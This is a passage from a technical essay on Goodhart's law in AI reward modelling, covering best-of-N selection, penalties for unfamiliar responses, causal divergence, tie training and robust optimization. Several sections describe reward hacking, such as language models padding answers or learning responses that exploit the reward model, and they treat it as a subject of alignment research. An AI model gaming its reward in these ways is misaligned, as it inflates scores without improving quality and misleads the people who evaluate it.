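| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline caused by sampling too many responses, and combining it with the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so poor that ignoring it worked best, and the penalty alone beat random choice. The tests included samples of a single response, which is equivalent to choosing at random, so random choice can't have been right much more than 17% of the time.

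The penalty does not, however, measure whether an answer is correct. A case study by Yu and colleagues suggests that it favours a familiar format. The instructions for GSM8K required the final number to follow a row of hash marks. Of 1,000 responses to one problem, the one the reward model ranked first was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues add that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty used alone at least filters out those in the wrong format. On BigBench-Hard, a response counted as familiar if it resembled an answer to a school maths problem, which also suggests that the penalty depends more on format than on reasoning. Favouring a familiar format is useful on a benchmark that requires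 a particular one, but these results are weaker evidence that the method would detect subtle exploits in open-ended writing.

The choice of features mattered. When the predictor learned the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 responses never exceeded 74.9%. A predictor that fits its training data better can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar text. The more elaborate predictors had about half the prediction error of the simple ones, but led to accuracies of 78–80% instead of 81–82%. Yu and colleagues think the elaborate predictors had also become too good at predicting the features of unusual responses. Developers therefore need to test the detector on some problems with known answers, because they can't judge it by its training error.

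The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and mainly one small reward model, so the results may not hold for much larger systems.

Yu and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the penalty can beat best-of-N. They assume that responses have normally distributed features and that quality is a linear function of the familiar features alone. They also assume that the reward model weights those features correctly, and that its only error is to give weight to unfamiliar ones too. Unfamiliar features can therefore never make a response better, so the theorem leaves out the method's main drawback.

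The theorem also leaves out extremal divergence. Under its assumptions, the quality of the response that best-of-N selects keeps rising with N. If the unfamiliar features add as much variance to the score as the familiar ones do, best-of-N achieves 71% of the best possible quality at every N. This shortfall is a regressional error, which can't explain why accuracy rose and then fell in the experiments.

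### Novelty and safety

Neither penalty provides any information about quality outside the familiar range. They reduce extremal failures by making the system less likely to choose unfamiliar responses, including good ones. Suppose one ordinary response in 10,000 is a brilliant solution. With β = 0.1, the chi-squared rule returns such a response at most 0.11% of the time, however many it draws. Best-of-100,000 with a perfect reward model would almost always find one. Yu and colleagues' penalty has a similar drawback, since an unconventional proof may have unfamiliar features even when the reward model scores it correctly.

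Hsu and colleagues try to adjust this trade-off for each prompt. Their rule moves between the straight-line weights of the chi-squared penalty and the exponential weights of the KL penalty. It becomes more cautious when many responses score close to the maximum, because there is then little to gain from the very top scores, and bolder when high scores are rare. In tests with up to 1,024 responses, the chi-squared rule stopped improving early, while the adaptive rule reached higher accuracy and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. But the adaptive rule uses only the scores, so it becomes bolder whether the rare high scores belong to brilliant answers or to exploits. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 responses.

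The other weakness is that bad responses can look familiar. If a tenth of ordinary responses are long and empty, and the reward model overrates them all, they can fill the whole top tenth from which Sriraman and Block's rule chooses. The chi-squared guarantee is weak here because ε is large. Yu and colleagues' predictor learns from both right and wrong responses, so the language model's common mistakes will look familiar too.

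Training could make this problem worse. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only for choosing among responses the language model had already produced. A language model trained to maximise the combined score could learn to produce responses that exploit the reward model and the predictor fails to flag.

*Pessimism's Paradox* found that reward hacking after conservative training was worst in the model whose responses were initially closest to the reward model's training data. This finding is based on only three conditions, all within one family of models.

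## When acting on the proxy does not move the target

Suppose a reward model scores long answers highly because good answers in its training data tended to be long. A language model can then learn to raise its score by padding a 200-word answer to 300 words without improving it. A penalty for unfamiliar responses may not prevent this, because 300-word answers are common. This is causal divergence, which the zero-disappointment theorem excludes by assumption.

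### Observing a high value and setting one

Statisticians write E[μ | V = v] for the average target among options with a proxy value of v. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation E[μ | do(V = v)] for the average target when someone sets the proxy to v, changing only the proxy and whatever it affects. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. More skilled players are taller on average, but practising does not make a person taller.

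A small model shows how far apart the two averages can be. Let a common cause U affect both proxy and target:

V = U + e and μ = U + f,

where U, e and f are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. U could be a writer's knowledge of a subject, V the length of the answer and μ its quality. The variance of V is 2 and its covariance with μ is 1, so E[μ | V = v] = v/2. An answer observed to have V = 4 has an expected quality of 2. If someone sets V to 4 by padding, U and f keep their usual distributions, and

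E[μ | do(V = 4)] = E[U + f] = 0.

Suppose a company estimates the relation by fitting a line to past answers and sets its lower bound two standard errors below the line. The standard error at V = 4 is √(13.5/n) for n observations.

| Observations | Standard error at V = 4 | Lower bound | True average after setting V to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 1.93 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 1.99 | 0 |

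More data makes the company more confident in the wrong number. With 10,000 observations, the margin would have to be 54 standard errors wide to reach the true value.

About 23 of the company's 10,000 answers have a proxy value above 4, and their quality lies around the line, so the company is not extrapolating. The line is correct for answers that reached that length without padding. Padding also fails to raise quality at ordinary proxy values. The line predicts a quality of 0.5 at V = 1, but answers padded to V = 1 still have an average quality of 0.

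Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure can occur without any uncertainty or misunderstanding of the relation. Someone with an accurate model of wind speeds could build so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. A method that penalises uncertainty would not help in such a case, because there is no uncertainty to penalise.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal failure by the variable that someone changes:

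- A shared cause. Setting U to 4 in the example raises both the proxy and the target to an average of 4, twice the quality that the fitted line predicts. But U no longer varies between answers, so the remaining differences in length say nothing about quality, and selecting by length gains nothing more. Similarly, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two tests while weakening the correlation between them.
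- An intermediary. Here the target affects some variable X, and X affects the proxy. Illness leads to visits to the doctor, and the visits lead to bad news. Someone who stays away from doctors hears less bad news and is just as ill.
- The metric itself. This is what padding does.

The first form can produce a real benefit, at least once. When it does, the shrunken estimate and the lower bound are too low, so causal errors don't always make an option look better than it is.

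### Does choosing among samples count?

Garrabrant writes that causal divergence disappears when someone only chooses among existing options by their proxy values. In the example, the longest of 1,000 answers has an average V of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3, which is half of V, as the line predicts. An average answer padded to the same length has an expected quality of 0. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise say that someone who misunderstands the causal structure but only selects among existing options will get regressional or extremal failures, not causal ones.

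Best-of-N is selection in this sense, provided the reward model learned from responses like those it now scores. Gao and colleagues seem to disagree. They imagine that informativeness causes both length and quality, and say that selecting on the reward model's score then produces longer answers that are no better. That is too strong if the answers come from ordinary sampling, since the longer ones would also be more informative on average. Their claim is true of the part of length unrelated to informativeness, which behaves like noise under selection. This agrees with their remark that causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their experiments, and it means we can't tell from their curves how much of the shortfall was causal.

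Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Under a KL penalty, the ideal trained model reweights responses by score alone. Equally scored responses to the same prompt keep their relative frequencies, so the average quality at each score stays the same, and the result amounts to selection. But actual training changes a model's general habits, and padding may be easier to learn than knowledge. If so, a larger share of long answers would be padded than before training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score, so the results don't clearly show extra causal failure.

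One form of pessimism does help here. The chi-squared guarantee from the previous section also covers padding, because a text's quality doesn't depend on how the model came to write it, so training changes only how often each text appears. The guarantee is useful only if the base model seldom produces badly overrated answers and training hasn't made them many times more frequent.

### Length and style as shared errors

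In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal divergence in AI. Reward models now provide one. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average or because it correlates with a causal feature. For a simplified version of DPO, they prove that either condition generally leaves the feature with some weight even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind removes only the estimation error.

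Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give length the same weight. They therefore share the same error, and disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal it.

A proxy's regression weight may be correct for prediction even when changing the proxy does not affect the target. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a reward model receives the exact length of a response but only a noisy measure of its content. Length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses, so ordinary regression gives it a weight of about 0.53, although changing the length has no effect on preference. A causal adjustment brought the weight to about 0, but the simulation's designer knew the causal structure.

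Moya and colleagues trained a language model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant attributes such as lobby size were correlated with quality in the training data. The model was 92% accurate when that correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as they added data.

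Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found a similar problem with two features that both affected the reward. They used real responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the reward as a weighted sum of the two scores. As the correlation between the scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new responses where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on responses like the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have shown little of this drop.

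### Experiments and altered training pairs

The most direct remedy is to set the proxy and measure the target. Suppose the company picks 200 answers at random, sets V to 4 for half of them and to 0 for the rest, and has experts judge their quality. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2. The fitted line predicts a difference of 2, ten standard errors from the true value of 0, so this experiment can refute the prediction. Fitting the line to a million observations would only have made the prediction more precise.

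Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which ordinary preference data can stand in for such an experiment. Two of these conditions are that the people who judge one kind of response must have the same preferences as those who judge other kinds, and that the data must contain every combination of the features that matter. Chat products often violate the first condition because users judge the answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask technical questions and also like technical answers, so their choices are a poor guide to what other people would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random and varying the features of responses.

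Developers can build some of this variation into the training data. Moya and colleagues add "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and pick the winner of each by a coin toss. Length can't predict a coin toss, so training on these pairs reduces its weight. In the simplest case of their theory, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)σ²),

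where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, and λ and σ² are the variances of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If a fifth of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, at most 44% of the weight remains. This is shrinkage applied to one feature, so unlike uniform shrinkage of the final score, it can change which response ranks first.

On the hotel task, ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation was reversed, and did not lower it when the original correlation held. The choice of ties also matters. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) used the ties on which the original model's implicit rewards for the two responses differed most. On a similar hotel task, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy under reversal, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

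In both hotel experiments, the researchers knew which attributes were irrelevant, but with ordinary text, someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about this work, accepted that the method can't improve on the best judgement available. It can only reduce the weight on features that would mislead a more careless judge.

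Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do not need a list of the irrelevant features. They have a language model identify the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. A rewrite may also change an answer's length, so they put some of the same pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where neither answer is useful, and label them as equal. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 81.2% to 87.8%.

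Srivastava and colleagues also used the new reward model for best-of-N and had GPT-4 compare its choices with those of an ordinary reward model. At N = 4 the new model's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and at N = 32 it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, it won about two thirds of comparisons in both cases, so its advantage persisted under stronger selection but didn't grow. However, GPT-4 may have some of the same biases as the reward models.

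### Separating causes inside the reward model

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the reward model instead of the data. They split its internal representation of a response into two parts and compute the reward from only the first. They train a second predictor to infer human preferences from the other part, and train the representation to make that predictor fail.

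To test the method, they planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred training responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, training on the altered data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and theirs by 1.7 points. A language model trained with their reward model solved 74.0% of maths problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model.

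It isn't clear why the method separates causes from correlates. The planted phrase and real quality both predicted preference in the training data, so driving everything predictive out of the second part could just as well move the phrase into the first. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that learning causal features without labels risks this kind of mistake. They tried a related adversarial design on data where some users judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The design helped when each group had judged some prompts of both types. When each group had judged only its own type, accuracy on the other type was below 55% for every design they tried.

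### Corrections that move the problem

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with penalties of different sizes for long answers. Between no penalty and the largest one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

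They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the bias or went too far. This holds even if the true quality of every test response is known, because the outcome also depends on which language model the developers train. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend examining the newly trained model's responses and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together.

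Manheim has suggested that mixing several metrics can soften causal errors. The shared-cause example supports this when an action affects only one of the metrics. With k metrics that each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1, the best prediction of the target is their sum divided by k + 1. Raising one metric by 4 then adds a false gain of 2.0 if it is the only metric, 1.3 if there are two and 0.4 if there are nine. But if padding raises all nine by 4, the false gain is 3.6, which is larger than the 2.0 from using a single metric.

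Comparing several metrics can also reveal an intervention on one of them. Among ordinary options, only about one in 200 has a difference of 4 or more between two of these metrics, so penalizing unusual combinations would often catch an answer whose length had been raised without changing the other metrics.

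## Whether a broader prior can cover these failures

Two of the company's mistakes came from possibilities its model left out. The fitted line might stop holding above a proxy value of 3, and length might not cause quality. A Bayesian can include both in the prior.

Suppose the company assigns probability p to a break that makes the option at V = 6 worthless, and 1 − p to the fitted line. The option's expected value is then 3(1 − p) instead of 3. An option at V = 3 is worth 1.5 either way, so the company should prefer it whenever p is above one half. If relations like this one break with frequency p, the forecast is right on average, even though the divergence is extremal.

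The same reasoning applies to padding. If q is the probability that length itself improves an answer by 0.5 per unit, then padding an average answer to V = 4 gives an expected quality of 2q.

The company's data provide little information about p, because so few observations lie above 3, and none about q. If quality equals V/2 plus noise with variance 1.5, length and quality have the same joint distribution as when a writer's knowledge causes both. Collecting more ordinary answers would therefore leave q at the value the company first gave it.

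### The claim and its premises

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, made the general case for this approach. In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. If its programmers penalise it only for running over babies, it runs over vases instead. It would do better to treat the baby as one example of the things people value, and to estimate how many unfamiliar objects are also valuable. The robot can also correct for human overconfidence. Suppose people value one object in three but first say one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six. The robot can learn that they keep guessing too low and raise its own estimate to one in three.

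The full argument has three premises:

- A probability distribution represents all the uncertainty about the target, including changes of regime, causal structure and people's mistakes in describing what they want.
- The system chooses the option with the highest expected value under this distribution.
- The distribution is correct.

The zero-disappointment theorem then implies that no predictable disappointment remains, however strong the selection. Armstrong concluded that people who properly account for all their uncertainty no longer have a Goodhart problem, but conceded that some human uncertainty might be impossible to include in the system's model.

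*Robust Delegation* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), the chapter of *Embedded Agency* on Goodhart's law, had earlier made the narrower claim that regressional divergence is the easiest kind to beat because one can "just use Bayes". Demski, who co-wrote the chapter with Garrabrant, soon withdrew even that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a response to Armstrong. The chapter's current text, which the two revised in August 2020, adds that Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute and deserve trust only under realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

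### Calibration and realizability

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v, the options it forecasts to be worth v are worth v on average. Demski argues that removing predictable disappointment requires this calibration, and that Bayesian updating does not guarantee it.

Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses about a reward model, that 10% of its top-scoring responses are bad or that 50% are, when the real share is 20%. The 10% hypothesis fits the data better, so after 1,000 responses the forecaster will almost certainly be convinced of it. More data will strengthen that conviction, even though twice as many responses are bad as the forecaster expects. If the hypotheses are instead 25% and 75% and the real share is 50%, the forecast will keep swinging between nearly 25% and nearly 75%.

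A calibrated learner would compare its forecasts with the results and adjust. In Demski's example, options with forecasts above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. The learner marks them all down, and an option with a forecast of 0.989 may become the new favourite. A Bayesian can't easily include this correction as a hypothesis, because it concerns its own forecasts and not the options. Demski thinks calibration deals with much of regressional divergence. Calibration helps less with extremal divergence, since a learner becomes calibrated through experience and has little experience of extreme values.

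One could try to make realizability true by adding hypotheses. According to *Against strong bayesianism*, complete success would require hypotheses that cover every way the universe could be, which in practice means listing all possible computer programs and working out what each one predicts. No real system can do this, because it is a small part of the world it is trying to model.

Some researchers therefore look for methods that don't need the assumption. Vanessa Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that infra-Bayesianism began as an attempt to analyse learning without it. Demski has explored "radical probabilism", which, according to MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), requires convergence without realizability.

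Armstrong agreed that the Bayesian approach needs realizability but thought it achievable for human preferences. Armstrong proposed defining the correct target as the output of a specified procedure that turns observations of people into a set of values. If the hypotheses include everything the procedure could produce, they include the correct target by definition. Armstrong added that the designers don't have to foresee every problem, as long as the system would recognise a problem when it met one. Demski was not persuaded that people have anything as exact as a utility function, and expected a method that tolerates false hypotheses to be more robust. Armstrong's definition also ensures only that the prior covers the procedure's output, not that this output is what people want.

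### Ten possible targets

Demski has another objection that applies even when the truth is among the hypotheses. If an almost-right target is unsafe to optimise, it is unclear why a weighted average of many such targets should be safe, since the average is also only almost right. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect it won't fail.

Suppose a system considers ten targets equally likely and has two options:

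| Option | Value on each of nine targets | Value on the true target | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −50 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The system chooses X and loses 53 compared with Y, but that doesn't prove it chose badly. If each target is the true one a tenth of the time, someone who faces many such choices will average 4 with X and 3 with Y, so the forecast of 4 will be right on average.

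But the choice depends heavily on the probabilities. If p is the probability that the true target is the one X harms, X is worth 10 − 60p, which falls to Y's value of 3 when p is 11.7%. A system that assigns 10% when the right figure is 12% therefore wrongly chooses X. The list of ten targets may also be incomplete. If there is a 2% chance that the truth is an eleventh target, on which X is worth −50 and Y is worth 3, then Y is better.

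Strong optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter. Demski points out that we need an assumption about what highly optimised options are like before we can expect the best-looking one to rarely be terrible for the true target. MIRI likewise questions whether a prior can account for the problems in proposals optimised to look good under that prior.

By Demski's first estimate, the true target needs a probability above one half before the system is guaranteed to give it any consideration. To see why, suppose that values on every target run from 0 to 1, that the true target has probability w, and that some option is worth 1 on it. That option's expected value is at least w. An option worth u on the true target has an expected value of at most wu + (1 − w), so the system can choose it only if

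u ≥ (2w − 1)/w.

The true target is guaranteed at least 0.89 when w = 0.9 and at least 0.33 when w = 0.6. There is no guarantee when w is 0.5 or less.

#### When hedging is cheap

Armstrong replied that this worst case applies only if the true value rises roughly in proportion to the resources spent on it. If the true value instead falls steeply when some key ingredient is lost, and the designers tell the system this, the system will protect that ingredient.

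A model that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), uses to study proxies illustrates how this can work. Value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each additional unit of either costs more than the last. A system that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero and ends with a total of 4.25, which is worse than a starting point of 3 and 3. Now suppose the system gives some probability to the right target, x + y, and the rest to happiness alone:

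| Probability of the right target | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Assigning even a 10% probability to hypothesis that include beauty helps, because adding a little beauty reduces happiness very little. A probability of 50% recovers nearly all of the lost value. But if every hypothesis omits beauty, so does their average, and the system behaves as in the first row. Neth similarly argues that every proxy in a set can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

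Demski's example of paperclips and staples shows the opposite case. A system thinks people are equally likely to want one or the other. An object that serves as both might take more material than either alone. If so, the system does best in expectation by making only paperclips or only staples. A broad prior therefore leads to compromise only when satisfying the candidate targets together takes few extra resources. Demski thought the targets might often agree to some extent, since all are meant to explain the same evidence about people, but doubted that this was enough.

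One commenter proposed that the system ask people for guidance whenever an option scores very badly under a plausible target. Demski agreed that uncertainty would give the system a reason to ask, but replied that further questions eventually stop being worth asking. There may be no available evidence that could distinguish the remaining targets, in which case the system will optimise their average as hard as before.

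Demski also mentioned replacing the average with a product, in which each target's value is raised to the power of its probability. An option worth zero on any target then scores zero. However, the result depends on where zero is set. Y scores higher if values are measured from −50, but X wins by 1,003.8 to 1,003 if they are measured from −1,000. Judging each option by its worst case would also favour Y, and wouldn't require probabilities.

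Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) defends choosing X in such cases. Armstrong argues that some apparent failures are optimal given the stated beliefs, and that people fear them because they know something about the target that those beliefs omit. For instance, someone alarmed by X may suspect that the true target is especially likely to be the one that a highly optimised option harms. Including this information would lower X's expected value. This is good advice for anyone who can identify what is missing, but alarm alone doesn't supply the right probability.

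### Opponents and random choice

Maximising expected value never requires a random choice, because the expected value of picking at random is an average of the options' expected values and can't exceed the highest of them. But being unpredictable often helps against an opponent. If a tax office always audits the returns with the highest suspicion scores, people who know the formula can file returns that score just below the cutoff. Demski therefore thinks adversarial divergence calls for randomisation, which isn't part of the simple Bayesian argument.

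One form of it is quantilisation, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution of options. Sriraman and Block's rule does this with a language model's responses. If the average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, the chosen option's value is overestimated by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all the error lies in the top fraction. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. A better proxy has a smaller c and so permits a smaller f for the same bound. Demski finds this appealing because it links the safe amount of optimisation to how much one knows about the target. Quantilisation still needs a trusted distribution and an estimate of c, and MIRI notes that nobody has said where these should come from.

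A Bayesian can include opponents in the prior, and Demski accepts that this kind of game theory is broadly compatible with Bayesian thinking. The third premise must then also cover the opponent's behaviour, and an opponent who knows the prior can look for actions that are unlikely under that prior.

### An approximate belief is also a proxy

The *AISC team report* generalises the objection. Let M(i) be the expected value of option i under an ideal belief that captures everything the system knows. The system can do no better than choose the option with the highest M(i). But writing down the right prior is hard, and exact updating takes too much computation, so the system has only an approximation, M̂(i). Choosing the highest M̂(i) uses a proxy for M(i), just as choosing by raw estimates uses a proxy for the true values. Selection will again favour the options that the approximation overrates.

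The second problem can be much smaller than the first. If a thousand options are equally good and their raw estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's estimate will be about 6.5 too high. If Bayesian estimates of the same options have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the winner's estimate will be about 1.0 too high. The AISC team hoped for this kind of improvement. But the errors may be larger or correlated. If the company's prior leaves out the break, its forecast is 3.0 too high for every option at V = 6.

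The system could add a distribution over the possible errors in its belief, but that distribution would also be approximate, so the same problem would arise at a third level. The AISC team suspected that extra levels don't help, because the first belief was already supposed to contain everything the system knew. If a second level improves on it, the first was built badly. Their best guess was that a good prior must include whatever the designers know about where the proxy could fail, with firm rules such as a ban on killing people as an extreme case. They said they were still confused about what makes a prior correct.

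The Bayesian argument establishes that, with a correct prior, selection causes no predictable disappointment from noise, changes of regime, misunderstood causes or opponents. But nothing in the method shows that a given prior is correct. Consistency is not enough either. Neth points out that a system can obey all the axioms of decision theory and still maximise something disastrous.

### Priors without data

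For many decisions, nobody has the records needed to check a prior even roughly. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses this problem. Smith takes the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something even harder to obtain. Smith thinks Bayesian correction may work very well for organisations that have many past estimates and precise measurements of the results. But few charitable programmes have such measurements, and some causes are entirely new.

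People then have to invent the probabilities. Smith expects that atheists asked for the probability of an all-powerful god would give answers such as 10%, 1% and 0.001%, which could lead to completely different decisions. Assigning equal odds to every possibility doesn't solve this because, in Smith's words, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Suppose researchers have tested a vitamin at one dose and a charity plans to give three times as much. Giving equal odds to a response curve that bends upwards and one that bends downwards adds no knowledge of the larger dose's effect, but asking a vitamin expert might. Smith recommends comparing several models, testing them in new settings and learning more about the subject.

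The best reply is that people have to act anyway, and their choices imply odds whether or not they state them. Smith quotes a version of this argument from Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI. Someone who picks Y over X in the ten-target example acts like an expected-value maximiser who puts the chance of harm above 11.7%. Stating the number lets others challenge it and shows how far it would have to change to reverse the decision. Selection can also bias Smith's alternatives. If a charity funds whichever programme looks good under the most models, luck will tend to inflate the number of models that favour the winner.

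Smith denies that people have to use probabilities to make decisions, and someone who chooses by the worst case doesn't need to estimate the chance of harm. For those who do use probabilities, the reply gives a good reason to state a prior, but not a reason to believe it. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with the true values, which it typically doesn't observe.

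## Optimising against the worst plausible relation between proxy and target

Distributionally robust optimisation is a general method for judging options by their worst case. The decision maker specifies an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions that might describe the world, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, notes that this method treats all distributions in the set equally and ignores all others.

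The company with the fitted line could use a set of two relations, one with the break above V = 3 and one without it. The worst case is then 0 for the option at V = 6 and 1.5 for the option at V = 3, so the company chooses the option at V = 3 without estimating how likely a break is.

A lower confidence bound also allows for a bad case, but usually within a single model. The company's margin at V = 6 covered only errors in the slope and height of a straight line, whereas an ambiguity set can include relations of other shapes.

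### A set priced by KL divergence

Hahami and colleagues apply the method to a reward model that gives each response a distribution p over possible scores r instead of a single score. An imaginary opponent replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but pays a price β for each unit of KL divergence from p:

robust reward = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + βD(Q‖p)}.

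The set has no sharp boundary, but distributions far from p cost the opponent more. To find the minimum, define

Q*(r) = p(r)e^(−r/β)/C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives

βD(Q‖Q*) = βD(Q‖p) + E_Q[r] + β log C.

The quantity in braces therefore equals βD(Q‖Q*) − β log C. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the opponent's best choice is Q* and

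robust reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The three rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special or limiting cases of this formula. As β grows, the opponent has to stay close to p, and the robust reward approaches the mean. As β falls towards zero, the robust reward approaches the lowest score with positive probability, which is the ensemble's minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

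For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Opponent's weight on the two low scores | Exact robust reward | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | −1.2 | −1.4 |
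| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.6 | −3.9 |

At β = 0.25, the opponent puts almost all the weight on the low scores. Raising their weight from 20% to 100% adds a penalty of 0.25 × ln 5 = 0.4, so the exact value is −2 + 0.4 = −1.6. The variance formula gives −3.9, or −4.5 with the usual sample variance, which divides by nine instead of ten. Both figures are below the worst member's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could equal either one. A normal distribution with this variance would include scores well below −2, but the ensemble contains none.

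Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. The exact formula is also sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

### What a KL set leaves out

The opponent can reweight the scores that the members gave but can't add a new one, because the KL divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has none under p. If all ten members give a bad response a score of 2, then C = e^(−2/β) and the robust reward is 2 for every β. No setting of β therefore protects against an error that all the members share, such as overrating a long, empty answer.

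Many other divergences, which have the form E_p[φ(Q/p)] for some function φ, have the same limitation. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that the set excludes new outcomes whenever φ(t) grows faster than t. Some divergences allow new outcomes, but according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), researchers often exclude distributions with new outcomes from the set anyway.

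Replacing the ensemble with a normal distribution gives every score some probability but helps little in practice. If p has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the robust reward at β = 0.25 is still 1.98. β would have to fall to 0.00125 for the robust reward to reach −2, and at that setting a response with a standard deviation of 1 would lose 400 points.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all ten scores from 2 to 1.9 gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them to −2 gives a distance of 4, even though the ensemble gave no probability to either new score. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) describes this ability to include new outcomes as the crucial advantage over divergence-based sets.

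However, including new outcomes does not guarantee a better choice. If the opponent can move each response's scores by an average distance of δ, the robust reward is the mean minus δ for every response, so the ranking stays the same. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that the kind of set, and not only its radius, determines which changes it protects against.

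### Worst-case regret

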